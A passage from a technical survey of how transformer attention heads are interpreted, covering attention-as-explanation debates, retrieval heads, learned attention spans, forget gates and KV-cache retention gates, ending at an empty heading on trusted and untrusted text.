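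Luger and colleagues also found, by inspection, a head with several unrelated behaviours. They knew from earlier work that it helps to compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also links the pieces of long words and of years, which the model splits into two tokens (1776 becomes 1 and 776). The head's internal vectors fall into three separate clusters, one for each behaviour. The maps suggested too broad a rule for years, however. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

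Another head's role was very hard to see on ordinary text, where its maps showed attention between places and people with no obvious relation. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They could confirm this pattern only some of the time in ordinary passages, and they think it is only part of what the head does.

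A map labels each column with a word, but the information a head uses at that position may have come from another word, as one of those passages shows. In a text about Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

Some roles are too vague to check. Earlier work found a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained such a question. It seemed to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single general behaviour, but say they lack a hypothesis precise enough to test.

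### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the models they studied were recurrent networks rather than transformers. Recurrent networks process tokens in sequence, so each token's vector also reflects the tokens around it. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the model classified the text from the average.

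Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was only about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately, which suggests that the mixing of words in the recurrent network partly caused the low correlation.

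They also changed the attention weights and left everything else the same. For many texts, they found a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original map emphasised "waste" and the altered one emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that a map cannot show that the model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as medical records that mentioned diabetes, where a few words carried most of the evidence.

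In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Zeroing the highest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, but in more than 80% of cases it did not change the model's decision. They then zeroed weights one after another until the decision changed, which usually took fewer steps when they ranked the weights by gradient than when they ranked them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, and warned that multi-head attention might behave differently.

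Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. So they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked on all four datasets they tested, although the maps differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word on its own. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating models' weights. The original weights had evidently captured something useful about the words.

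Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some of the earlier tests were uninformative. On two news datasets, forcing the attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so the models barely needed attention for those tasks. They ended by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction Kadem and Zheng later took up. They accepted that their own results should worry anyone who wants an attention map to be the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

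Much of this dispute does not affect claims about heads. If a different attention map could give the same prediction, that undermines an explanation of the prediction, such as "The model classified this review as negative because of the word 'waste'." It does not undermine "This head attends to the previous token," which only describes the attention weights. A weak correlation between attention and word importance does not undermine that description either, since a head can reliably attend to the previous token even when that token has little influence on the final output.

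The objections apply again once someone claims that the model depends on the head's pattern. The comparison with equal weights is still a useful test, because if equal weights worked just as well across many texts, the pattern would not matter. A single unchanged prediction is weaker evidence in a transformer than in these older models, because hundreds of other heads may supply the same information. Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared eight seeds to see how much maps vary without any deliberate change, and Bali and colleagues later made a similar comparison for heads.

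A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer, so by the middle of the model the vector at "a" can carry information about Zambia. This makes it especially risky to say that a head keeps a particular word available. Claims about distance are a little safer, but they describe only a vector's position, and its content may come from much earlier text.

### Weights and the size of values

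An attention map also leaves out the transformed value, $W_O v_s$, which each weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product:

$$c_{ts} = \left\| a_{ts} W_O v_s \right\|$$

A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed value of length 0.1 contributes 0.06. One with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed value of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much.

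Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, an older transformer in which tokens can also attend to later ones. BERT's input contains special markers that separate passages. Earlier studies had found that these markers received a large share of attention, but they found that the markers generally contributed little. Where a separator received more attention, its transformed value tended to be shorter (rank correlation −0.69). Ordinary words showed almost no such relation (−0.06). This explains why an earlier study could change the attention to separators with little effect on BERT's predictions.

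Common words also had shorter transformed values, although they did not receive systematically less attention. Counting attention weights therefore tends to overstate how much separators, punctuation and common words contribute to a head's output. The Mistral census counts attention weights, so its 17.3% for distant function words may correspond to a much smaller share of the heads' output.

A vector's length is also a limited measure of its effect on the answer, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction unrelated to the answer.

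### Heads that use a passage without copying its words

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) takes direction into account. Its method, LOCOS, is meant for questions whose answer depends on a passage's meaning. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and help the model answer "Yuki", a person the passage connects with the tower. Older methods miss this head because they look for heads that attend to the same token the model then produces.

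LOCOS uses the vector $u_y$ that the model's final layer assigns to the correct answer token $y$. The contribution of position $s$ through a head is

$$\phi_{ts} = u_y \cdot \left( a_{ts} W_O v_s \right)$$

which is positive if the head pushes the output towards the answer. In an example that Gema and colleagues use, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes about 0 to "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and contributes 1.3. To score a head, they add up its contributions from the relevant passage and subtract those from an equal length of average text elsewhere in the context.

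They checked the selection by ablating the selected heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on NoLiMa, a set of questions about one sentence hidden in a long text, where the question and the sentence share few words. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average query, so that the current question could no longer steer the head's attention. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, with 50 heads ablated.

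| How the heads were selected | Answer score |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Attended token matches the produced token, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Attended token matches the produced token, on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention to the relevant passage compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS also beat both token-matching methods in the other five models.

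The fourth row is the fairest test of whether the head's output matters, because that method differs from LOCOS only in using the weight $a_{ts}$ in place of $\phi_{ts}$. This attention-only version achieves about half of LOCOS's improvement over the best token-matching method. Ablating the heads selected by LOCOS lowered the score more in three of the six models and about as much in two. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads selected by the attention-only version lowered the score further, to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. One can therefore find many of these heads from attention maps by comparing the right positions, but less reliably than with LOCOS.

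The result may be circular, since LOCOS picks heads that push towards the answer and removing them makes the answer less likely. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they think also push strongly towards the answer but from elsewhere in the text. Performance stayed near the baseline. This control is not decisive, because a head can also get a negative score by pushing against the answer from the relevant passage, and removing such a head should do no harm.

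Results on other tasks are better evidence that the LOCOS heads are not simply important for everything. Ablating them left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts close to normal. In Qwen3-8B, it also cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In the Gemma and OLMo models, however, ablating heads chosen by token matching lowered accuracy on that test more. In five of the six models, the LOCOS heads also mattered for questions that could be answered by literal copying, so they do not specialise in meaning alone.

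LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it can miss heads that act through later layers. Gema and colleagues compared its ranking with one based on swapping the activations of individual heads, and found that the top ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the selected heads as a group that retrieves information together, and do not claim that each head is essential to retrieval.

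## Gates on distance: which heads ignore far text

An attention map can show that a head gives distant text little weight, but not whether the model would predict just as well if the head could not attend to that text. Models that learn a limit on how far a head can attend during training provide better evidence, because they make every prediction with the limit in place.

### Learned spans in a character-level model

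In 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers to predict text one character at a time. Each head learned its own span, beyond which the soft mask described earlier removes all keys. The smaller models had 12 layers of 8 heads. Their training loss was

$$L = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_T) + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures prediction error, $z_i$ is the span of head $i$, $M$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on long spans.

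With a limit of 8,192 characters, the average span was only 314 characters, or roughly 50 English words. A larger model with 24 layers averaged 245. In a 12-layer model with a limit of 4,096, all the heads in the lowest five layers had the minimum span of 32 characters, while a few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand. Spans tended to be longer in higher layers, but the increase was uneven.

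These short spans did not noticeably hurt prediction. On a standard test of Wikipedia text, the 24-layer model needed 1.07 bits per character, while Transformer-XL, an earlier design with an average span of 3,800 and about a third more parameters, needed 1.08. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of span. Raising the span limit also improved predictions, even though the average span stayed low, which suggests that the few long-range heads helped prediction.

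### How the price and the starting point affect spans

The penalty coefficient on span was $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-6}$ in most runs. At that value, a single head with a span of 4,000 adds 0.001 to the per-character prediction loss, equivalent to about 0.0014 bits per character. Training favors a shorter span if the distant text improves predictions by less than that. A span of 32 therefore does not show that distant text was useless to the head, because the benefit may have been smaller than the penalty.

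Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on span length, to a quarter of its usual value when the span limit was 8,192, because spans would not otherwise grow past 4,000. The average span of 314 therefore comes from a run with a weaker penalty than the model whose lowest five layers had minimum spans, so the two cannot be compared fairly.

The starting point also affects the learned span. Every span starts at zero, so at first no head can attend more than 32 characters back. The mask is flat except along a sloping edge 32 characters wide, and a small change in $z$ affects only the keys on that edge. A key 2,000 characters back gives the span no learning signal until the edge reaches it, however useful the key would be. For the span to grow that far, the keys at the distances in between have to improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty on longer spans. Heads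 in the lowest five layers may have had no use for distant text, or the keys in between may not have helped enough for their spans to reach it.

More recent designs have the same problem. *LoGo* (2026) uses a gate to decide which tokens get global attention. Before training, the gate's decisions are close to arbitrary, so enforcing them strictly from the start can stop the global part of the model from learning. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) derives an extreme case, which it calls router collapse. If the gate switches global attention off for every token, the prediction loss no longer pushes the gate to switch it back on, and the penalty on global attention keeps it off. The remedy is to switch global attention on at random during training, with a probability of about 0.1. So a gate that is almost always closed can be a sign of failed training.

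The setup cannot explain all of the pattern in the spans, because all heads started with the same span and had the same penalty on span length. The differences between them therefore arose in training. We can trust the finding that some heads benefited much more than others from a long span, but the exact lengths depend heavily on $\lambda$.

A single span can also hide variation within a head. In another version, Sukhbaatar and colleagues computed each span from the current text, with a limit of 1,024 characters. This version predicted as well as the one with fixed spans, and its spans averaged 149 characters, compared with 123. The spans grew at the beginning of words and in the middle of compound words, for example when the model had to predict the "l" in "overlook".

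### Heads that learn how sharply to attend

A head can also ignore most of the text by concentrating on a few tokens, near or far. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, let each head learn how sharply to concentrate. They replaced the softmax with a function called entmax:

$$a_{ts} = \left[(\alpha - 1)\,\ell_{ts} - \tau_t\right]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero, and $\tau_t$ is chosen so that the weights sum to one. Each head learns its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes the ordinary softmax, which never gives a token exactly zero weight. Higher values can give tokens zero weight, as the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 shows.

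| $\alpha$ | Oldest token | Middle token | Newest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Correia and colleagues trained translation models this way and studied the heads of the English-to-German one. To check the patterns they saw, they calculated scores from its attention weights and compared them with scores from two other models, one with softmax and one with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5.

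In the adaptive model, four heads attended mainly to the previous token, giving it a median weight of 95.9%. The softmax model had three such heads, with a median of 93.5%. Another head in the adaptive model, with an $\alpha$ of 1.91, usually attended to the current token but spread its attention over neighbouring tokens when they were pieces of the same word. Two heads in the adaptive model scored 88.5% and 89.8% on a measure of this merging behaviour, while no head in the softmax model exceeded 80%.

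One head responded to questions. When the current token was a question word such as "what", the head gave 99.5% of its attention to the question mark at the end of the sentence. It could attend to this later token because this part of the translation model reads the whole sentence at once. The corresponding heads gave the question mark 98.5% in the softmax model and 97.0% in the model with fixed $\alpha$.

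The previous-token and question heads appeared in three separately trained models, which is some evidence that these patterns are stable. But all the scores measure attention, and Correia and colleagues did not ablate the heads, so it is unclear how much the translations depended on those heads.

The question head also shows why $\alpha$ is hard to interpret. Its $\alpha$ was 1.05, almost the same as softmax, yet nearly all of its attention went to one token. Correia and colleagues point out that the query and key weights can grow or shrink to make attention sharper or flatter at any $\alpha$ above 1, so they also measured how many tokens received nonzero weight. The value of $\alpha$ also doesn't indicate distance, because a sharp head can attend to the previous token or to one far away.

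The starting value seems to matter less for $\alpha$ than for spans. The $\alpha$ values started at random, and the loss did not penalize them. One head's $\alpha$ fell to about 1.3 early in training but ended near 2, making the head one of the sharpest in the model.

### Local and global heads in the Forgetting Transformer

The Forgetting Transformer has no fixed span, because it computes its forget gates from the text. Lin and colleagues illustrated the gates' effect with two heads from different layers. In one, the gates reduced the influence of most earlier tokens almost to zero, and attention stayed close to the current token. In the other, the decay was much weaker and attention reached across the whole context. They also showed 16 more heads from four layers. These examples show that both behaviours occur, but not how common they are. The attention maps also omit weights below 0.1,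 so attention spread thinly over thousands of tokens would not appear.

In a later pruning study, Lin and colleagues skipped the computation for keys whose bias had fallen below the threshold $\delta$, and recorded the share of attention computation skipped in each of the model's 576 heads. The model has 760 million parameters, a context of 4,096 tokens, and 24 layers of 24 heads.

The distribution had two clear peaks. Most heads either skipped most of their computation, which made them local, or skipped little or none of it, which made them global. The majority were local. The mix was similar in most layers, but the first two had only local heads. Over the whole model, pruning removed about 70% of the attention computation, and this figure was about the same for all nine combinations of three model sizes (125 million to 760 million parameters) and three context lengths (4,000 to 16,000 tokens).

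The two peaks do not necessarily mean that there are two distinct kinds of head. Suppose a head has a constant gate and can reach back $w$ tokens in a sequence of length $L$. The share of query-key pairs it skips is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{w}{L}\right)^2$$

With the threshold of −34.3 calculated earlier and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, constant gates would give these savings:

| Constant gate | Reach in tokens | Share skipped |
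|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 326 | 85% |
| 0.94 | 554 | 75% |
| 0.98 | 1,698 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 3,413 | 3% |
| 0.999 | Whole sequence | 0% |

A head would save between a quarter and three quarters of the computation only if its gate were between about 0.94 and 0.983. Even if heads had a smooth range of decay rates from very fast to very slow, most would therefore save either less than a quarter or more than three quarters. The exact range would be different in practice because real gates vary from token to token and thresholds differ between heads. The distribution of decay rates would be better evidence of two kinds of head than the distribution of savings.

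### What the unchanged loss establishes

To check whether pruning hurt performance, Lin and colleagues trained models with and without it. The loss was almost identical at every position in the text, with differences no larger than they would expect between training runs. The models also retrieved a sentence hidden in a long document equally well. At the shortest context length, average accuracy on ten short tests was 49.45% with pruning and 49.06% without it. At the longest, it was 49.06% with pruning and 49.20% without it.

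The two sets of models came from separate training runs, so this was not a before-and-after test of the same heads. But the bound already guarantees that pruning any one model changes very little. The comparison shows that a model can learn just as well when the skipped keys are left out of the computation during training.

The bound and the comparison show that the local heads do not need far tokens, at least in a model trained with forget gates. The gates also did not make the model worse overall. At 360 million parameters, perplexity was 6.62 with forget gates and 6.82 for an otherwise similar transformer with a standard position encoding instead. That advantage shrank in larger models. Lin and colleagues suggest that forgetting may matter less when a model is large relative to its context, so much larger models might have a smaller share of local heads.

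As with learned spans, every head started local. Lin and colleagues initialized the gates' biases to zero, which gives an average gate of about 0.5 and a reach of about 50 tokens. Heads that ended up global had to learn to forget more slowly, while those that ended up local may have changed little. Unlike learned spans, though, the gates had no penalty on long reach.

Lin and colleagues also tried starting the heads with a range of decay rates, but found this no more useful than starting them all at zero. However, starting at zero performed extremely poorly for gates that did not depend on the text. The text-dependent gates evidently moved far enough from their local start for the model to predict well, but this does not show that each head would have ended up local from a different start.

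The pruning results also don't show what the local heads compute. A head that attends only to the previous 50 tokens could copy the previous word, join the pieces of a long word, or contribute almost nothing, and the savings would be the same in each case.

It is also unclear whether the same heads would be local in another run. Lin and colleagues trained three seeds of a 360-million-parameter model but compared only the loss. The heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start, so there is no reason to expect the seventh head, for example, to be local every time. The number of local heads in each layer could recur, or a head with the same function could appear in a different place. The steady saving of about 70% in nine models suggests that the overall share of local heads is fairly stable, but the layer-by-layer results come from one model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also found only short-range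 heads in the lowest layers, although both designs started all heads with a short reach.

### Learned forgetting in recurrent heads

The largest Forgetting Transformer in these two studies had 760 million parameters. Forget gates are more common in recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size instead of keeping every key and value. Many newer models are hybrids of recurrent layers and ordinary attention. A recurrent head's forget gate shrinks the contents of the head's memory at each token, so the decay rate limits how long information can last.

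*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports a split much like the one in the Forgetting Transformer. The model's 15 recurrent heads have the same design, but after training, six had half-lives of 1 to 3 tokens and nine had half-lives of 5 to 322. The paper calls these groups the fast and slow pools. The gap between the pools is small compared with the range inside the slow one, so the half-lives could equally form a continuous spread. The paper notes that showing the model uses the slow heads for long-range prediction would require an ablation that was not run.

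In other models, as with ALiBi, some of the spread across heads exists before training. For example, *M²RNN* (2026) gives each head different initial values for the parameters that control forgetting.

The split also depends on the task. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) trained recurrent models with eight heads to copy long sequences. In one design with a single decay rate per head, half-lives exceeded a billion tokens. In another, they were about 200,000 tokens, apart from one head near 10,000. Switching off forgetting while the models read the sequence left their accuracy unchanged to three decimal places. None of these heads was local, presumably because copying a whole sequence requires remembering all of it.

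Two other designs in the same paper had a separate decay rate for each of the 128 key channels in a head. Every head had some channels that kept information for a long time and others that lost almost everything after a single token. The long-lasting channels averaged 89 per head in one design and 72 in the other. "Local" and "global" would therefore describe individual channels in these models better than whole heads.

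Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, changed the decay rates of larger models directly. They used Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent. Each head $h$ computes its gate at token $t$ as

$$\text{gate}_{t,h} = e^{-\lambda_h \delta_{t,h}}$$

where $\lambda_h$ is a learned rate for the head, unrelated to the price of a span, and $\delta_{t,h}$ is a step size that depends on the text. Two heads with the same rate can therefore forget at very different speeds. With a rate of 0.01, the half-life is 69 tokens if the step is always 1, but 693 if it is always 0.1. Other operations can also erase information from the memory, so the gates give only an upper limit on how much survives.

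Doubling every head's decay rate shortened the models' written reasoning by 12.2% to 22.6% on a development set of mathematics problems, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slowing the decay lengthened the reasoning in all 18 text settings tested and lowered accuracy in 17 of them. The models' behaviour thus depends on how fast their recurrent memory decays. But the experiment changed every head's rate by the same factor, so it cannot show which heads need to remember distant text.

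### Whether long-range work needs global heads

Results from models without gates suggest that the share of local heads depends on how the model was trained. Ghaddar and colleagues restricted heads in the Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens, without retraining, and searched for the heads whose restriction did least damage. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on finding facts hidden in long texts fell as follows:

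| Share of heads restricted | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1 |
| 25% | 98.9 |
| 50% | 90.3 |
| 75% | 72.7 |
| 87.5% | 42.5 |

At 75%, the best fixed ranking of heads from local to global scored only 64.9. The Forgetting Transformer lost about 70% of its attention computation without measurable harm, but it was trained with gates from the start. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one counts heads and the other measures computation. Still, the damage in Qwen3 is a reason not to assume that most heads in an ordinary transformer can do without distant text.

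Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, measured how much each head of Qwen3-1.7B contributed to the correct answer in a long-context retrieval task. Only a few heads in any layer contributed much, and these were mostly in the deeper layers. The team kept full attention in the heads they judged critical, replaced it in the others with linear attention (a recurrent form with a fixed-size memory), and then trained the model further. With seven linear heads for every full one, the model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every full-attention layer. This supports a division of labour between heads, but the linear heads are not necessarily local, because their memory can still carry distant information in compressed form.

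A model may not need any single head to cover the whole context if its heads cover it together. *CoWindow Attention* (2026) gives every key-value head in a layer access to recent text and divides the rest between them, so each head ignores most of the distant text. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, accuracy was 89.73%, compared with 89.97% for full attention.

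## Gates on individual tokens: which heads keep protected tokens

A rule can protect a token from removal, or a head can learn to keep it. Only learned protection is evidence about the head, since a rule keeps the token whether or not the head uses it.

Forget gates alone cannot show that a head has learned to protect tokens, so the evidence has to come from gates that treat tokens separately. Most of these designs exempt some tokens by rule, so we can't use their results for those tokens to infer what the heads learned.

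### How later tokens remove earlier ones

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, let each token reduce the attention that all later tokens give to a particular earlier one. Their method takes the logits of one ordinary head in a layer and uses them a second time, as removal scores. It sets negative scores to zero, so that a score can only reduce attention. It also sets to zero every score for the first token and every score that a token gives itself. These are its two exemptions. If $S_{us}$ is the remaining score that token $u$ gives to an earlier token $s$, the total against $s$ at position $t$ is

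$$F_{ts} = \sum_{u=s+1}^{t-1} S_{us}$$

Every head in the layer then subtracts $F_{ts}$ from its logit for $s$. If two later tokens give $s$ scores of 2 and 1, the total is 3, and the exponential for $s$ falls to about 5% of its former value. The total never decreases, so a token suppressed this way stays suppressed.

In the text "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", the answer is 3. With Selective Attention, the second assignment to x can remove the first and leave the older y=7 alone, which a forget gate cannot do. On longer problems of this kind, small models with Selective Attention reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 training steps, when standard models were at 26%. The standard models caught up by the end of training, but their accuracy fell to 70% when the test used only two possible values for each variable instead of 1,000. The models with Selective Attention stayed at 100%.

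In this design, the attention map of the head that supplies the removal scores is easy to misread. A large logit on an old token means that the head attends to the token now and that the whole layer will attend to it less from the next position on. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the head was keeping the token available. Leviathan and colleagues reused a head in this way because a token often becomes unnecessary once a later token has absorbed its content.

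Anagnostidis, Pavllo and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Context Pruning for Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Transformers*, added a similar mechanism to trained GPT-2 models and then trained them further. Each layer has an extra set of queries and keys that serve only for pruning. From these, each token $u$ computes a factor $k_{us}$ between 0 and 1 for every earlier token $s$. The factors multiply:

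$$I_{ts} = \prod_{u=s+1}^{t} k_{us}$$

Every head in the layer adds $\log I_{ts}$ to its logit for $s$. The factors in $I_{ts}$ can be exactly zero, and a single zero removes the token permanently. A token cannot remove itself, but it has no other protection, so the first token can be removed like any other. Training starts with high factors, which keep nearly all tokens, and a penalty then encourages removal.

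With about 80% of a 1,000-token context removed, perplexity was slightly lower than in an ordinary GPT-2 model with the same further training. Punctuation triggered most of the removals, although layers differed. Anagnostidis and colleagues suggest that details within a sentence matter less once the sentence has ended. The punctuation finding does not identify which tokens survive.

### One mask for a whole layer

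Both methods apply the same mask to every head in a layer, so they can show differences between layers but not between heads. Leviathan and colleagues searched for the smallest cache that let one 12-layer model with Selective Attention match a standard model's perplexity on 512-token texts. The seventh layer needed 168 tokens, while seven other layers needed 8 each. On one text, the fifth layer of a 12-layer model left the periods at the ends of sentences unmasked.

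The mask subtracts the same amount from every head in that layer, so any difference in how much the heads attend to a period comes from their own queries and keys. Perhaps one head uses the periods and the others ignore them, so we can't conclude from the mask that the heads in that layer keep periods. A shared mask also limits what the heads can learn. When Liu trained two heads in one layer to keep complementary sets of tokens, Selective Attention and Dynamic Context Pruning failed on all 15 seeds.

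The layers' masks were similar across 1,000 texts. They were sometimes also similar across two training runs, but Leviathan and colleagues call that evidence anecdotal.

They also trained models without the exemption for the first token, and the loss barely changed. In a 12-layer model it was 2.641 without the exemption and 2.637 with it, and in an 18-layer model the two losses were almost identical. These models evidently did not need the exemption, but the loss doesn't show why. They may have learned to keep the first token, or they may have removed it and done about as well without it. Checking the removal scores for the first token in these models would show which happened.

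### Gates that score each token on arrival

To compare heads, each head needs gates of its own. Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, came close by giving a retention gate to every key-value head, which is a set of keys and values that several attention heads may share. When token $s$ enters the cache, the gate computes a number $\beta_s$ between 0 and 1 from the token's vector. After $t - s$ further tokens, its retention score is

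$$\beta_s^{\,t-s}$$

When the cache is full, the method deletes the token with the lowest score. A token with $\beta = 0.999$ still has a score of 0.37 after 1,000 tokens, while one with $\beta = 0.9$ is down to 0.35 after only 10. An old token can therefore outlast a much newer one. But each token's $\beta$ is fixed when it arrives, so a later backspace could not remove a mistyped letter from the cache.

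Bui and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the gates. During training, they added a bias of $(t-s)\log\beta_s$ to each key's logit. They trained the gates to keep predictions close to the original model's and to predict the text accurately, with a penalty when the scores in a key-value head added up to more than a set capacity, usually 256. After training, the gates only determine which tokens to delete, and no rule exempts any token.

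However, the formula favours recent tokens. If a gate gives every token the same $\beta$, the oldest token has the lowest score, and the cache keeps a window of the most recent ones. The gates also start with $\beta$ very close to 1 for every token, so a gate that had learned nothing would tend to produce the same window. In one of Bui and colleagues' examples, a head in layer 1, the window appeared because the scores were nearly uniform, although they present such windows as a strategy that emerged from training. A window of recent tokens is therefore weak evidence that the head learned a local role. Keeping an old token while dropping newer ones is better evidence of learning, because the gate must give them different values of $\beta$.

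They looked at which tokens remained after Qwen3-4B had solved one competition mathematics problem with room for 256 tokens in each key-value head.

| Key-value head | Tokens it mostly kept |
|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 5 | Function and filler words, such as prepositions, "wait" and "let" |
| Layer 6, head 4 | Recent tokens |
| Layer 9, head 7 | The problem statement |
| Layer 15, head 5 | Recent tokens |
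| Layer 27, head 2 | Periods |
| Layer 32, head 2 | Numbers and mathematical operators |

Averaging over heads would have hidden that one head kept mostly periods, because punctuation had low scores on average. The marker that opens the text and words from the problem, such as "walk" and "minutes", had high average scores even though no rule protected them.

All of these readings come from inspecting a single problem, and Bui and colleagues did not ablate any of the heads. Their accuracy tests evaluate all the gates together. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-4B solved 75.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 65.5% with the full cache. The gates clearly kept enough useful tokens, but that could be true even if only a few heads affected the result. If a head has no effect on the output, training its gate to match the original predictions does not favor keeping one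 token over another, so any pattern in what it keeps would come from the penalty or from chance.

The gates can also discard tokens that a task needs. On a test of retrieving arbitrary entries from a long list of key-value pairs, accuracy was 66% with the full cache and zero when the gates kept 4,096 tokens. A gate must score each token before the question appears, and nothing in a random entry indicates that it will be more useful than the others.

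### Counting what a head keeps

Lists of the tokens a head keeps most often are hard to interpret because some tokens are very common. In *Fast KVzip*, Kim, Han and Yun (2026) trained gates to predict the highest attention each token receives when the model repeats a text. They applied the gates to Qwen2.5-7B-1M on English books and code, with room for 36% of the tokens overall. They then grouped the key-value heads by the share of tokens each one kept. Heads that kept less than 5% kept mostly punctuation and line breaks. In heads that kept between 5% and 90%, common tokens appeared among both the most kept and the most deleted.

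Random deletion would produce the same result. Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains "the" 5,000 times, more than any other token, and a head keeps a random 40% of all tokens. It will keep "the" about 2,000 times and delete it about 3,000, so "the" will come first on both lists. Evidence that a head selectively keeps "the" would be a rate clearly above 40%.

The heads that kept very little are more informative, because if frequency alone determined which tokens they kept most, their lists would include common words as well as punctuation. But commas and periods were also among the tokens these heads deleted most. The heads therefore kept some punctuation marks and deleted many others, and the lists do not show what distinguished the two.

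Periods stand out in three different settings: a layer of a small model with Selective Attention, one key-value head in Qwen3-4B, and probably the sparsest heads in Qwen2.5. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one method, but the reason for it is much less certain. Bui and colleagues hypothesise that a period summarises the sentence before it. The period may instead be an attention sink. The gates in *Fast KVzip* cannot separate these explanations because they predict attention, and sinks receive a lot of it. One could test this by replacing the value at a period with the value at another period. If the period is only a sink, the model should lose little information about the sentence.

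### Comparing scores between heads

Scores from different heads may not share a common scale, even when a gate scores every token in every head. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that adding the same number to all of a head's scores changes neither the order of the scores nor, in their design, the attention weights. A head with a higher average score therefore does not necessarily need to keep more tokens. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) addresses this problem by having all gates share their final scoring step, so that tokens can be ranked together across all layers and heads. The paper also finds that a few heads preserve tokens over long distances, while many lose them quickly.

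Gu, Yang and colleagues had to protect some tokens by rule to make their gates learn. In their first attempt, all tokens ended up with nearly the same score, which gave no basis for choosing which to delete first. If every token receives the same bias, softmax cancels it and the original model's predictions do not change. The frozen model was trained with full attention, so the prediction loss favours nearly equal biases. They then exempted the first four tokens and a recent window, and forced the remaining tokens to share a fixed total.

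The exemption for the first tokens mattered here, though it had not for Selective Attention. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B with a quarter of an 8,000-token context in the cache, exempting only the recent window lowered the average score on a set of long-context tasks from 67.6 to 57.8. The learned gates did not make up for the missing exemption, at least after only 100 training steps.

The same model provides evidence that heads differ in how many tokens they need to keep. Gu, Yang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the same total cache between key-value heads:

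| How they divided the cache | Average score |
|---|---|
| Equally | 58.9 |
| By how widely each head's attention was spread | 67.6 |
| The same unequal shares, shuffled between heads | 57.1 |

The shuffled version is a good control because it changes only which head gets which share. Unequal shares helped only when the right heads had the large ones. The gap of about 10 points is far larger than the 0.28 difference between two seeds of the standard setup. But the experiment tests how many tokens a head needs. It doesn't test whether the head needs periods, numbers or names.

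### Gates on trusted and untrusted text

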